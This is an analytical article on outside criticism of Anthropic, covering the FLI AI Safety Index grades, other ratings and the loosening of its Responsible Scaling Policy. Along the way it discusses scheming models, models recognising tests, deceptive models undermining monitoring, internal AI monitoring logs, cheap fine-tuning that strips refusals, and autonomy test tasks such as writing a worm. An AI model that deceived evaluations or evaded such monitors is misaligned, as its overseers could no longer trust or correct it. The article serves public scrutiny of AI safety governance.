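# Outside criticism of Anthropic, the AI developer that ranks highest on safety

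## What Anthropic promised and who judges it

Anthropic is an American company that develops artificial intelligence (AI). Its main product is Claude, a family of large language models. These AI systems learn from enormous amounts of text and can then write, program and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in January 2021 after disagreements over AI safety. Two of them, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, run it as chief executive and president.

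Anthropic is a frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest capability available, and it has a reputation as the most careful of them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a recurring report in which a panel of experts grades AI developers from A to F, ranked it first among nine companies in July, with a C+. Every earlier edition had also ranked it first. Much of the outside criticism of Anthropic is about how to interpret a first-place ranking with a C+ grade.

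The company is also a public benefit corporation, an unusual legal form in which the directors of a for-profit company must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, gives that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, so the directors must now consider the returns of many more shareholders. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), the offering raised a record $81.3 billion, and early trading briefly valued the company at over $2 trillion.

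### The founding argument

Anthropic builds AI even though its leaders think it may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document that sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) deny that this is a contradiction and call it a "calculated bet". They argue that if powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic takes part, it is better to have careful developers at the frontier than to leave it to people who care less about safety.

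*Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives Anthropic's fullest early explanation of why it works at the frontier instead of studying only smaller models. It argues that the worst problems might appear only in systems near human ability, and that some safety techniques work only on large models. The company also expected that, if future models turn out to be very dangerous, only work with large models could produce convincing evidence of the danger.

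Large models are expensive, so Anthropic needs revenue to develop them. Askell and colleagues describe commercial success as central to the mission because it makes frontier research possible and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. Anthropic also hopes for a "race to the top", in which a careful company at the frontier leads rivals to raise their standards. When it announced its governance structure, Anthropic acknowledged that this works only if the company stays technically and commercially viable.

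The obvious danger in this plan is that safety-minded people might speed up the technology they fear. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2023 and made promises to guard against it. It said it would soon publish commitments to develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards, and that it would let an independent organisation evaluate its models' abilities and safety. To avoid speeding up progress, it generally did not publish its research on raising capabilities. It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, and it began offering Claude to the public only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic also wrote that if the evidence suggested nobody could make very advanced AI safe, its role would be to sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could work to prevent the development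 of dangerous systems.

In a note titled *Anthropic*, the independent writer Andy Matuschak found this statement unpersuasive on AI risk. Matuschak objected that founders, funders and employees would all face enormous incentives to accelerate, and that a company claiming it will resist them should explain at length how. Matuschak also found no explanation of why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Anthropic has since made public a governance structure that addresses these incentives directly by changing who elects the directors, but influence on other labs is harder to design for.

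Dario Amodei still makes much the same founding case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI carries fixed odds of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build the technology and how societies govern it, so it matters who builds it. But this case relies heavily on the premise that powerful AI is "coming regardless". If Anthropic's own work brings powerful AI closer, the company is partly responsible for making that premise true.

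### Catastrophic risk and voluntary rules

In this debate, catastrophic risk means the risk of harm on the scale of mass casualties or worse. It excludes everyday chatbot failings, such as bias and made-up facts.

One route to catastrophe is misuse, where a person uses a model to do harm, such as making a biological weapon or carrying out a large cyberattack. Another is loss of control, where an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it and they cannot stop or correct it. Anthropic used chess to explain why people might miss the warning signs. Humans overseeing a system more capable than themselves would be like novices, who cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves.

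Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August edition of the company's recurring assessment of the risks of its own models, covers biological and chemical weapons, misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and the automation of AI research. It includes automated research because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. This could leave people much less time to fix other problems.

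The company judged it very unlikely that its models had severe and pervasive misalignment that it had failed to notice. It also listed ways in which it could be wrong. For example, models might recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence than it looks. Since outsiders can't look up the true risk, they have to decide how far to trust the company's reasoning.

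For most of Anthropic's history, no law dealt with these risks directly. Anthropic gave this as a reason for its unusual governance, saying that AI had advanced faster than the kinds of laws and norms that restrain other hazardous industries. Frontier developers therefore wrote rules for themselves, and Anthropic (2026) still describes its own as a "voluntary framework". A company can change rules it wrote for itself, and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

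Holden Karnofsky, a member of Anthropic's staff, replies in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that the company always had the right to revise the policy. It had even warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Karnofsky grants that readers could easily have thought the policy was more binding. His reply is a fair reading of the text, but it also confirms that a voluntary policy can guarantee little.

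According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the policy institute GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for binding laws in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and the European Union (the AI Act). But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the July Index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative in place. One of the five aims in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is for AI safety to become a universal practice "backstopped by law".

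### What critics examine

Most of the scrutiny falls on the scaling policy, the Trust and the race for capability.

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's policy for managing catastrophic risk. In the first version, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, issued on 24 February 2026, and critics question the value of the remaining commitments.

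The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) have no financial stake in Anthropic and have the right to elect most of its directors, which should make the board answer to more than its investors. Critics ask whether the trustees would use that power against the company's commercial interests, and how much it matters when the co-founders hold 50.1% of the general votes.

Anthropic competes with OpenAI, Google and others to build the most capable models, and critics say it speeds up a race whose dangers it describes better than almost anyone. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026. A pause in releasing models does not necessarily mean a pause in training them.

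### Who the critics are

In the foreword to the company's benefit report, Daniela Amodei claims significant progress and adds that nobody should have to take that on faith. A wide range of people have not accepted the claim on her word alone.

The most visible judges are the seven reviewers who graded the companies for the July Index. Most are academics, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The panel also includes Sneha Revanur, who runs the advocacy group Encode. Axios cautions that the Future of Life Institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns.

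Readers should know that the institute does campaign as well as grade companies. On the day of the stock market listing, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, drew attention to a statement from the institute in which "leading figures" condemned Anthropic for a reckless race to recursive self-improvement. This doesn't make the grades wrong, and the fact that Anthropic keeps coming first counts against any suspicion of a grudge.

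Policy institutes such as GovAI work more slowly, studying how the company's policies operate and what each revision changed. Robert Trager, one of the July reviewers, also holds a post at GovAI. Corporate-law scholars study the Trust, but a few are hardly outsiders, since Anthropic credits John Morley of Yale Law School and Noah Feldman of Harvard Law School with helping to design and test it.

Independent writers also judge Anthropic, and they often read its documents more closely than anyone else. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes that the main objections to the constitution come from people who find it absurd and unnecessary and from people who think it does not go nearly far enough.

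Critics also disagree about what they want from the company. Some want it to improve. The Future of Life Institute, for example, recommended alongside the July grades that Anthropic restore the promise to pause, replace qualitative danger thresholds with quantitative ones, and set stronger safeguards on military use. Others want frontier development stopped, and campaigners for a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) have repeatedly protested against Anthropic and its rivals.

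Anthropic could satisfy critics who want reform by publishing a number or restoring a promise. A better scaling policy matters little to critics who think no company should be training these systems, and Anthropic can only answer their objection with its original argument for founding the company.

### Two standards

Suppose a firm has its nine cars crash-tested. All nine fail, but one fails by much less than the rest. An employee who has to drive today should take that one. But an inspector can't use the ranking to decide whether any of the cars belongs on the road, because the ranking could have been the same if all nine had passed.

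The employee applies a relative standard, which for AI means comparing a developer with its rivals. The inspector applies an absolute standard, which means judging whether the developer's precautions are enough for the risk, whatever its rivals do. The analogy is too favorable to AI in one respect, because car makers have agreed crash tests and frontier developers have nothing equivalent. In requesting quantitative thresholds, the reviewers are more or less asking for a test with a pass mark.

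Anthropic has invited judgement by both relative and absolute standards. Its founding argument is relative, since it depends on the alternative being someone less careful. Its 2023 commitment, to go beyond certain capabilities only if it could meet safety standards, did not mention rivals and is about as absolute as such a promise can be. So a defender who cites the founding argument and a critic who cites the commitment may both represent Anthropic accurately without answering each other. The July Index also mixes the two standards. The Future of Life Institute told its reviewers to grade against "absolute performance standards", but the published table reads like a ranking.

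People at Anthropic have written fairly candidly about the gap between the two standards. Askell and colleagues say that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. They describe the company's strategy as a bet that taking part is better than abstaining, shaped by competition and lack of time, and they accept full responsibility for the company's actions. A critic who holds to the absolute standard can accept this description and still object that a missing precaution is necessary, even if competition explains its absence.

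## How the safety grades are made and why the leader gets a C+

Seven people read the same file of evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. The Future of Life Institute converted the letters to numbers, averaged them, and then averaged those averages to get the overall grades, including Anthropic's C+. Both the ranking and the grade depend on choices made in this process. Under a different rounding rule, Anthropic would have received a B-.

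### From evidence to a letter

The Future of Life Institute begins with 37 indicators, which are specific things to check about a company, such as whether it pays outsiders to report flaws in its models. It sorts them into six domains:

- **Risk assessment:** the tests a company runs for dangerous capabilities.
- **Current harms:** results on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), protection of users, and the company's record of real incidents.
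- **Safety frameworks:** written policies for managing severe risks, such as the RSP.
- **Existential safety:** plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human ability.
- **Governance and accountability:** the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing:** what the company discloses, and how it behaves in debates over regulation.

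Staff at the institute then collect evidence on each indicator. For the July edition, they relied mostly on public material up to 3 June 2026, such as company reports, research papers and news coverage. They also emailed the companies a 35-question survey about things companies rarely publish. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it. Because the evidence was cut off in June, the grade does not reflect Anthropic's stock market listing or its November pause in releasing new models.

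Each reviewer gave a company a single letter grade for a whole domain, from A+ to F, rather than scoring the 37 indicators individually, and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute assigned reviewers to domains by expertise, so not every reviewer graded every domain. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so an outsider can't tell whether a C+ means that every reviewer gave a C+ or that half gave a B+ and the other half a D+.

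The institute gave reviewers a one-line description of each letter grade so that they would apply an absolute standard. For safety frameworks, a B means a robust framework with defined thresholds and oversight and only minor gaps. A C means a basic framework that lacks clear thresholds or detail on governance. The descriptions don't compare companies with each other, and the reviewers seem to have followed them, since a curve would normally give the best of nine companies an A rather than a C+. But reviewers have to judge for themselves which gaps are "minor", so two who agree on every fact about Anthropic's policy could still differ by a full letter.

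The last step uses the American college scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 points, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains with equal weight.

### The arithmetic

The Future of Life Institute gave the top three companies these grades in July. The points beside each letter come from the scale above.

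| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ (2.3) | C+ (2.3) | C+ (2.3) |
| Current harms | B- (2.7) | C (2.0) | C (2.0) |
| Safety frameworks | B- (2.7) | C+ (2.3) | C (2.0) |
| Existential safety | D+ (1.3) | D+ (1.3) | D (1.0) |
| Governance and accountability | B (3.0) | C (2.0) | C- (1.7) |
| Information sharing | B+ (3.3) | B- (2.7) | B- (2.7) |
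| Average of the letters | 2.55 | 2.10 | 1.95 |
| Published score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |
| Published grade | C+ | C | C |

Anthropic's six letter grades add up to 15.3 points, an average of 2.55, but its published score is 2.66. The institute probably calculates the score from the exact domain averages and rounds down only when it prints a letter. A domain average of 2.95 would then appear as a B-, because a B requires 3.0. Rounding down would make every published score higher than the letters suggest, as is the case for all three companies.

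The overall grades follow the same rule. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Alibaba Cloud a D- for a score of 0.98, 0.02 points short of a D.

The numerical scores are a better guide than the letter grades, which are rounded down. Anthropic's score of 2.66 became a C+ (2.3), although it is much closer to a B- (2.7). Rounding down also explains OpenAI's apparent decline from a C+ in December to a C in July, when its score fell by only 0.03. The text of the July report still calls OpenAI's score a C+, although the table has a C.

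Anthropic would get a B- rather than a C+ without existential safety, its weakest domain. Its letter grades in the other five domains average 2.80. Calculating that average from the published overall score instead, to allow for rounding, gives roughly 2.85 to 2.94, which is a B-. Anthropic's highest grade in any domain was a B+, and the reviewers found room for improvement in all of them.

The overall grade also depends on weighting every category equally, so existential safety counts no more than information sharing. Someone who thinks loss of control is the main danger may find that strange. If existential safety made up half of the total, Anthropic's letter grades would average 2.05, a C.

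A deeper problem with using an average as an absolute standard is that a company can make up for a weak plan for controlling AI by publishing more documents. A car inspector would fail a car with bad brakes even if its seat belts were good. If companies were likewise judged by their lowest grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would both get a D+.

### Where Anthropic's lead comes from

Anthropic's letter grades are higher than OpenAI's by 1.0 grade point in governance, 0.7 in current harms, 0.6 in information sharing and 0.4 in safety frameworks. The two companies have the same letter grades in risk assessment and existential safety. The Future of Life Institute says OpenAI is narrowly ahead in risk assessment and Anthropic leads the other five domains, so Anthropic's lead in existential safety must be too small to change the letter.

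Governance, the domain with the largest gap, covers only whistleblowing, with three indicators, and legal structure, with one. The institute scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 across 29 items, and the leaders' scores were close, at 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google and 5.4 for OpenAI. Anthropic got full marks for provisions specific to AI safety, such as protecting employees who report a breach of the RSP, but it got 3 for how it investigates reports and 0 for checking whether its whistleblowing system works.

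The gap in governance therefore probably comes from legal structure and track record. Anthropic has its Trust, and reviewers found that the records of OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not match their written policies, citing retaliation complaints at DeepMind and an alleged firing at OpenAI. The institute knew of no recent public case of retaliation at Anthropic, but this is only weak evidence in Anthropic's favor, because employees who fear retaliation may also stay quiet.

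In information sharing, Anthropic is the only one of the nine companies that publishes both a description of how it wants its model to behave and its system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts. But the published prompts cover Anthropic's consumer apps and not the interface for software developers, and the programmer Simon Willison found that they leave out the descriptions of the model's tools.

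In the current harms category, reviewers praised Anthropic's benchmark results and its refusal to allow domestic surveillance. They marked down OpenAI and Google DeepMind over lawsuits that blame chatbots for suicides. The reviewers' freedom to choose their own weights visibly affected this category, since they explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case, although several of the nine companies do it.

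Anthropic might have expected to do better on risk assessment. One reviewer credited it with strong tests for whether models can do AI research on their own, and for scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it. But two reviewers thought OpenAI's tests covered the widest range of risks. The panel also found that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models in the Index. These trials are controlled experiments that measure how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute had credited Anthropic with the only such trials involving biological risk.

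Anthropic's lead is largest in how the company is organised, what it publishes and how its current products behave. Its safety framework is also somewhat better than OpenAI's. The panel saw almost no difference between the two companies in testing for severe dangers or in planning to keep control of future systems. The domain grades mostly support one panelist's complaint of "safety-washing", in which companies market their products as safer than the alternatives even though the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

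### Why existential safety scores so low

For this domain, the Future of Life Institute says companies should ideally have detailed research agendas that are "highly likely to solve" the core problems of alignment and control. They should state when they would halt development and what they would do about serious warning signs. They should also explain how they would prevent extreme concentration of power and share the benefits if AI caused mass unemployment. An A requires "quantitative safeguards", but the institute found no company with a public plan that put a number on the chance of losing control.

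Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, asked for proof that companies could reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. He said in a statement, which the Future of Life Institute published with the December 2025 edition, that companies instead admit the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three, and can neither justify nor improve those figures.

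A defender of Anthropic could reply that nobody knows how to calculate such a probability for AI. Engineers can estimate a reactor's accident risk partly from the failure rates of its components, but a language model has no comparable list of parts. So the test may be impossible to pass today, which by the absolute standard is a reason not to build the system yet.

The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute says these three scored above the rest only because they had done more relevant research and supported outside researchers more. Several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards recursive self-improvement and risking an irreversible loss of control. One called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate".

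Anthropic has promised to monitor its own use of AI by keeping central logs of all critical AI development work and having AI systems search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour. But some stricter controls, such as technical barriers to unauthorised changes to a model, appear in its Responsible Scaling Policy only as recommendations for the whole industry. The policy also accepts that AI systems will do much of the research behind future risk assessments, and that models good at deception could undermine that research. OpenAI has described a working system that reviews everything its internal coding agents do, including their written reasoning. This may be one reason Anthropic's longer list of safety papers did not earn it a better letter grade.

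One reviewer also attacked the research itself. Anthropic has invested heavily in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. In 2025 Dario Amodei set a goal of having tools by 2027 that could "reliably detect most model problems". The reviewer made three objections to relying mainly on this approach:

- "Detection is not prevention", because finding a dangerous tendency does not remove it.
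- Finding most problems is not enough if one of the remaining ones could be catastrophic.
- Looking inside the model draws attention away from the setting in which people use it.

A tool that finds a dangerous tendency before release can prevent harm if the developer then holds the model back, just as a smoke alarm saves lives because people leave the building. The objection about detection is therefore a little hasty. The value of detection depends on what the company has committed to do about a bad result, so the panel's criticism of the dropped pause commitment is relevant here too.

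The point about "most" problems is harder to answer. Anthropic's best reply is that it does not depend on any one method. Its researcher Sam Bowman has argued for continuous testing and several overlapping safety mechanisms, so that one can catch what another misses. This works well if the mechanisms fail for different reasons, but much less well against a model that can recognise and deceive all of them.

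Another reviewer doubted that alignment should be the main strategy, noting that some of the largest harms so far come from models that are arguably too obedient. A chatbot that flatters a user in a mental health crisis, or helps a hacker, is in a sense doing what the user wants. This is a useful warning about the word "aligned", but it is little help in judging whether a more capable system would stay under human control.

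### Four editions, one plateau

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) gave Anthropic its first grade, a C, in December 2024. Anthropic has had a C+ ever since. The table combines the results from that edition, July 2025, the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and July 2026.

| | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's grade | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
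| Anthropic's score | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| Second-place score | 1.55 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | B | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | B- | C+ | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D | D | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | C+ | A- | B- | B |
| Information sharing | D+ | A- | A- | B+ |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

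The jump in the first half of 2025 came mainly from information sharing, which rose from a D+ to an A-, and governance. Anthropic seems unlikely to have become that much more open in seven months. The institute changed many of its indicators and some reviewers between those editions, so part of the jump probably reflects these changes.

Anthropic's governance grades also call for caution. In July 2025 the company had no public whistleblowing policy, and the Future of Life Institute recommended that it publish one. Anthropic later did, but its governance grade was lower after it published the policy (B) than before (A-). One cause may be that the July 2025 edition counted lobbying under governance, while later editions moved it to information sharing.

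Since July 2025 the overall score has moved by no more than 0.03, which is too little to be meaningful. If one of four reviewers grading a domain changes a grade by a full letter, the domain average moves by 0.25 and the overall score by about 0.04. Replacing a single reviewer could have the same effect. Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur have served on every panel, which provides some continuity.

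The most surprising change is in safety frameworks, where the panel's average grade for Anthropic rose from a C+ to a B- even though the company dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The grading scale helps explain the rise because it rewards clear thresholds, risk models, assigned responsibilities and documentation, and the revised policy has more detail on several of these. The scale has no criterion for whether a company will keep its promises when doing so becomes difficult. A reviewer could therefore think the new policy was better written but less binding than the old one, and still raise the grade.

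Two findings hold despite these problems of comparison. Anthropic has ranked first every time, although its lead over second place shrank from 0.58 points in the first edition to 0.38 in the latest. Its grade for existential safety has never risen above a D+, even as the method and the panel changed.

### Other ratings

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' published policies for managing AI risk, had similar results in 2025. Anthropic came first with 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 22%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 18%. SaferAI rated no company's risk management better than "weak", and Anthropic's score was lower than in the group's first ratings in October 2024.

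SaferAI's 2025 results are only partly independent confirmation, because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own safety frameworks domain, though its reviewers decide the grades. Still, SaferAI used its own scoring, and it also ranked Anthropic first and found its policy well short of adequate. SaferAI has updated its ratings since, most recently in July 2026.

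AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluates how companies try to avert catastrophic risks. The institute used the project's list of technical safety research and extended it to May 2026. The list includes 46 publications from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI. Anthropic's lead is recent, since DeepMind published 13 of the listed works in 2023 and Anthropic only 7. The count measures effort better than progress, because a paper adds the same amount whether or not its method works.

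### How much weight the grades can bear

The Future of Life Institute's campaigning is an obvious reason to doubt the grades. The institute chose the indicators, picked the reviewers and compiled the evidence, which sometimes includes its opinions. The file that reviewers read on existential safety included the claim that Anthropic had "arguably become the leading driver of the superintelligence race". That may be true, but it is a judgement, and Anthropic could fairly object to its inclusion in a file of facts.

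An indicator that is even harder to defend records whether a company has endorsed the institute's October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Six Anthropic employees had signed it, but none of the company's leaders had. A company could oppose the ban for good reasons and still be careful, so this indicator measures agreement with the institute at least as much as safety.

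Signing the letter probably has little effect on the overall grade. It is one of ten indicators in one of six domains, so with equal weights it would count for a sixtieth of the total. Z.ai's chief executive signed the letter, and the company still got a D for information sharing.

A panel unusually worried about AI might mark every company down, which would make the C+ too harsh but leave Anthropic in first place. The institute acknowledges that panelists' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments", but says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest.

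The French developer Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the Index penalises companies with open-weight models, which customers can download and fit with their own safety controls. It also argued that a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. These objections do little to change the comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI, since both sell access to models they control.

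The heavy reliance on disclosure is a bigger problem for the ranking. Reviewers can easily check whether a company has published a policy, but rarely whether its employees follow it. This likely helps Anthropic, which publishes more than its rivals. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it may undervalue things that are hard to measure, such as safety culture. It cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. The Institute says it chose indicators for which public evidence shows meaningful differences between companies. That is reasonable, but it means a careful but secretive company would do badly.

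Disclosure can also count against a company. The evidence on existential safety included Anthropic's admission that deceptive models could undermine its monitoring. A company that never discussed the problem would have given the reviewers less to criticise. Openness probably still helps Anthropic overall, since information sharing is its best domain.

The institute wants the Index to change companies' behaviour by creating "reputational pressure". Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies and that more than half of them now answer it. Anthropic published the whistleblowing policy that the institute had asked for, but it has not replaced its qualitative danger thresholds with numbers, which the institute had already asked for in December 2025. Unlike a whistleblowing policy, a numerical threshold might limit which models a company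 can train.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions people who buy AI products that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use. The scores are for companies, and are based mostly on what those companies have written down.

The most serious limitation is that nobody checks the companies' answers. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. For example, the evidence file relies on Anthropic's own reply to the survey when it describes the company's safety framework as "substantially implemented", meaning that most of its policies and safeguards are in operation.

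## How the scaling policy was loosened between 2023 and 2025

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and revised it three times by May 2025. The revised policy still required Anthropic to stop scaling if its safeguards weren't ready, and some of its rules were more precise. But it also left more decisions to management, and several of the revisions lowered the standard the safeguards had to meet.

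### The original rule

The policy consists of if-then commitments, which require Anthropic to have certain safeguards in place if a model becomes able to help cause a certain kind of harm. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 covers harmless systems such as chess programs. Anthropic put Claude 2, its latest model in September 2023, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but add little to what a search engine offers.

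ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It left the definitions of ASL-4 and higher levels for later.

Some risks come from people using a model, but others begin as soon as the model exists, because someone could steal its weights (the numbers that training produces) and run it without any of the company's controls. Anthropic therefore promised to have strong security before it trained an ASL-3 model and strong protection against misuse before it released one. It also promised to pause if it fell behind, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

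### A bioweapons test, step by step

Suppose Anthropic wants to know whether a model it is training could help someone make a biological weapon. Under the first version of the policy, the company would ask biosecurity experts who might attempt an attack and how. It would then define which kinds of help would make an attack much more likely than search engines and textbooks already do, and design tests for "warning signs" that a model can give such help or soon will be able to.

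The tests have to measure the model's knowledge, even if safety training has taught it to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) can almost certainly remove those refusals for less than 1% of the original training cost, so a model that refuses to discuss anthrax can still belong at ASL-3.

Anthropic promised to run these tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. It also aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so if the dangerous ability would appear at 600 units of effective compute, the tests should trigger at 100. A model tested at 99 units would pass, and its next test would come at 396, which is past the intended trigger but still below 600.

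If ASL-3 security was ready when the tests triggered, Anthropic could switch it on and continue training. Otherwise it had to pause and study the model. If the tests had been too cautious, it could write new ones, get the board to approve the change and resume. If the model was close to the danger level, training had to wait for the safeguards. If the model had already passed it, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

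Anthropic could also release the protected model only if world-class experts had tried and failed to get dangerous help out of it. It expected this testing to take at least "many dozens of hours" per topic.

The main advantage of this design is that the company sets the rules before it has a valuable model waiting for release. But the bioweapons rules were never as firm as the procedure suggests. Anthropic was still developing the tests, had not published its first work on them, and warned of disagreements about "every layer" of the problem. Outsiders could not tell where the planned pass mark would be.

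### Old and new wording

This table shows the rules before and after each change Anthropic made to its 2023 policy, in versions 2.0 (October 2024), 2.1 (March 2025) and 2.2 (May 2025).

| Subject | Old rule | New rule | Changed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons threshold | Access to the model would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use such weapons | 2.0 |
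| Autonomy threshold | Passing half of a set of practical tasks triggers ASL-3 | Similar abilities trigger further testing and preparation | 2.0 |
| Testing interval | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Every fourfold increase, or six months of accumulated improvements | 2.0 |
| Safety buffer | Sixfold | No fixed size | 2.0 |
| Theft by states (ASL-3) | States cannot steal the weights "without significant expense" | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic are out of scope | 2.0 |
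| Security for models that automate AI research | At least ASL-3, with a higher standard expected | ASL-3 for replacing an entry-level researcher, at least ASL-4 for dramatically faster progress | 2.1 |
| Next safety level | Define ASL-4 tests before training ASL-3 models | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level | 2.1 |
| Theft by insiders (ASL-3) | Excludes "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Excludes "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" | 2.2 |

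### Version 2.0 replaces fixed tests with judgement

Version 2.0 made the largest changes. SaferAI responded by cutting Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. It objected that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with qualitative descriptions, so the public had fewer commitments it could verify and had to trust the company more.

The rules for safeguards support this criticism. In 2023, Anthropic gave a rough number of hours for expert testing and promised to keep logs of users' prompts to ASL-3 models and the models' responses for at least 30 days. In version 2.0, Anthropic explicitly declined to specify the hours, the testers' level of access or the pass mark, and it promised to keep logs only for as long as necessary.

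Anthropic also loosened the autonomy rules. The first version listed five sample tasks, such as building a simple computer worm and setting up a fake copy of Anthropic's own service to steal customers' access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and passing half the tasks would trigger ASL-3. In version 2.0, Anthropic turned this trigger into a "checkpoint" because it no longer thought these abilities were dangerous enough to need ASL-3.

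SaferAI's criticism fits the weapons threshold less well. Careful readers could have disagreed about what the old wording meant by a "substantial" increase in risk. The new version described an attacker with funding, up to a year to work and no specialist knowledge, and compared what that person could do using the model with what they could do using the online resources of 2023. Anthropic kept its list of worrying abilities private, but it had not published one in 2023 either.

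Anthropic also added a numerical threshold for AI research. It estimated that growing computing power, better algorithms and improvements after training had increased the effective compute of the best models about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024. A model would cross the threshold if it helped achieve two years of that growth in one year, a roughly thousandfold increase (35 × 35).

Version 2.0 also changed the burden of proof by requiring Anthropic to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it couldn't, it had to treat the model as dangerous. This is a better rule than a fixed test when the test might miss something, but it is easier to bend because someone has to decide whether the case is good enough.

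That decision belonged to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. According to Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the new officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company. The two had to share their decision with the board and the Trust before going ahead, but did not need approval from either. A commenter in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, called this "strictly worse" than the old arrangement. The commenter argued that staff would now design tests as they went along and send the results to a chief executive with a huge incentive to release the model.

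The commenter's worry about incentives is fair, but "strictly worse" goes too far. Version 2.0 also introduced written reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards, internal criticism of those reports and a roughly annual outside review of whether Anthropic had followed its procedures. These additions make it easier to find out later how the company reached a decision, though they do less to stop a bad one.

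### The clause about competitors

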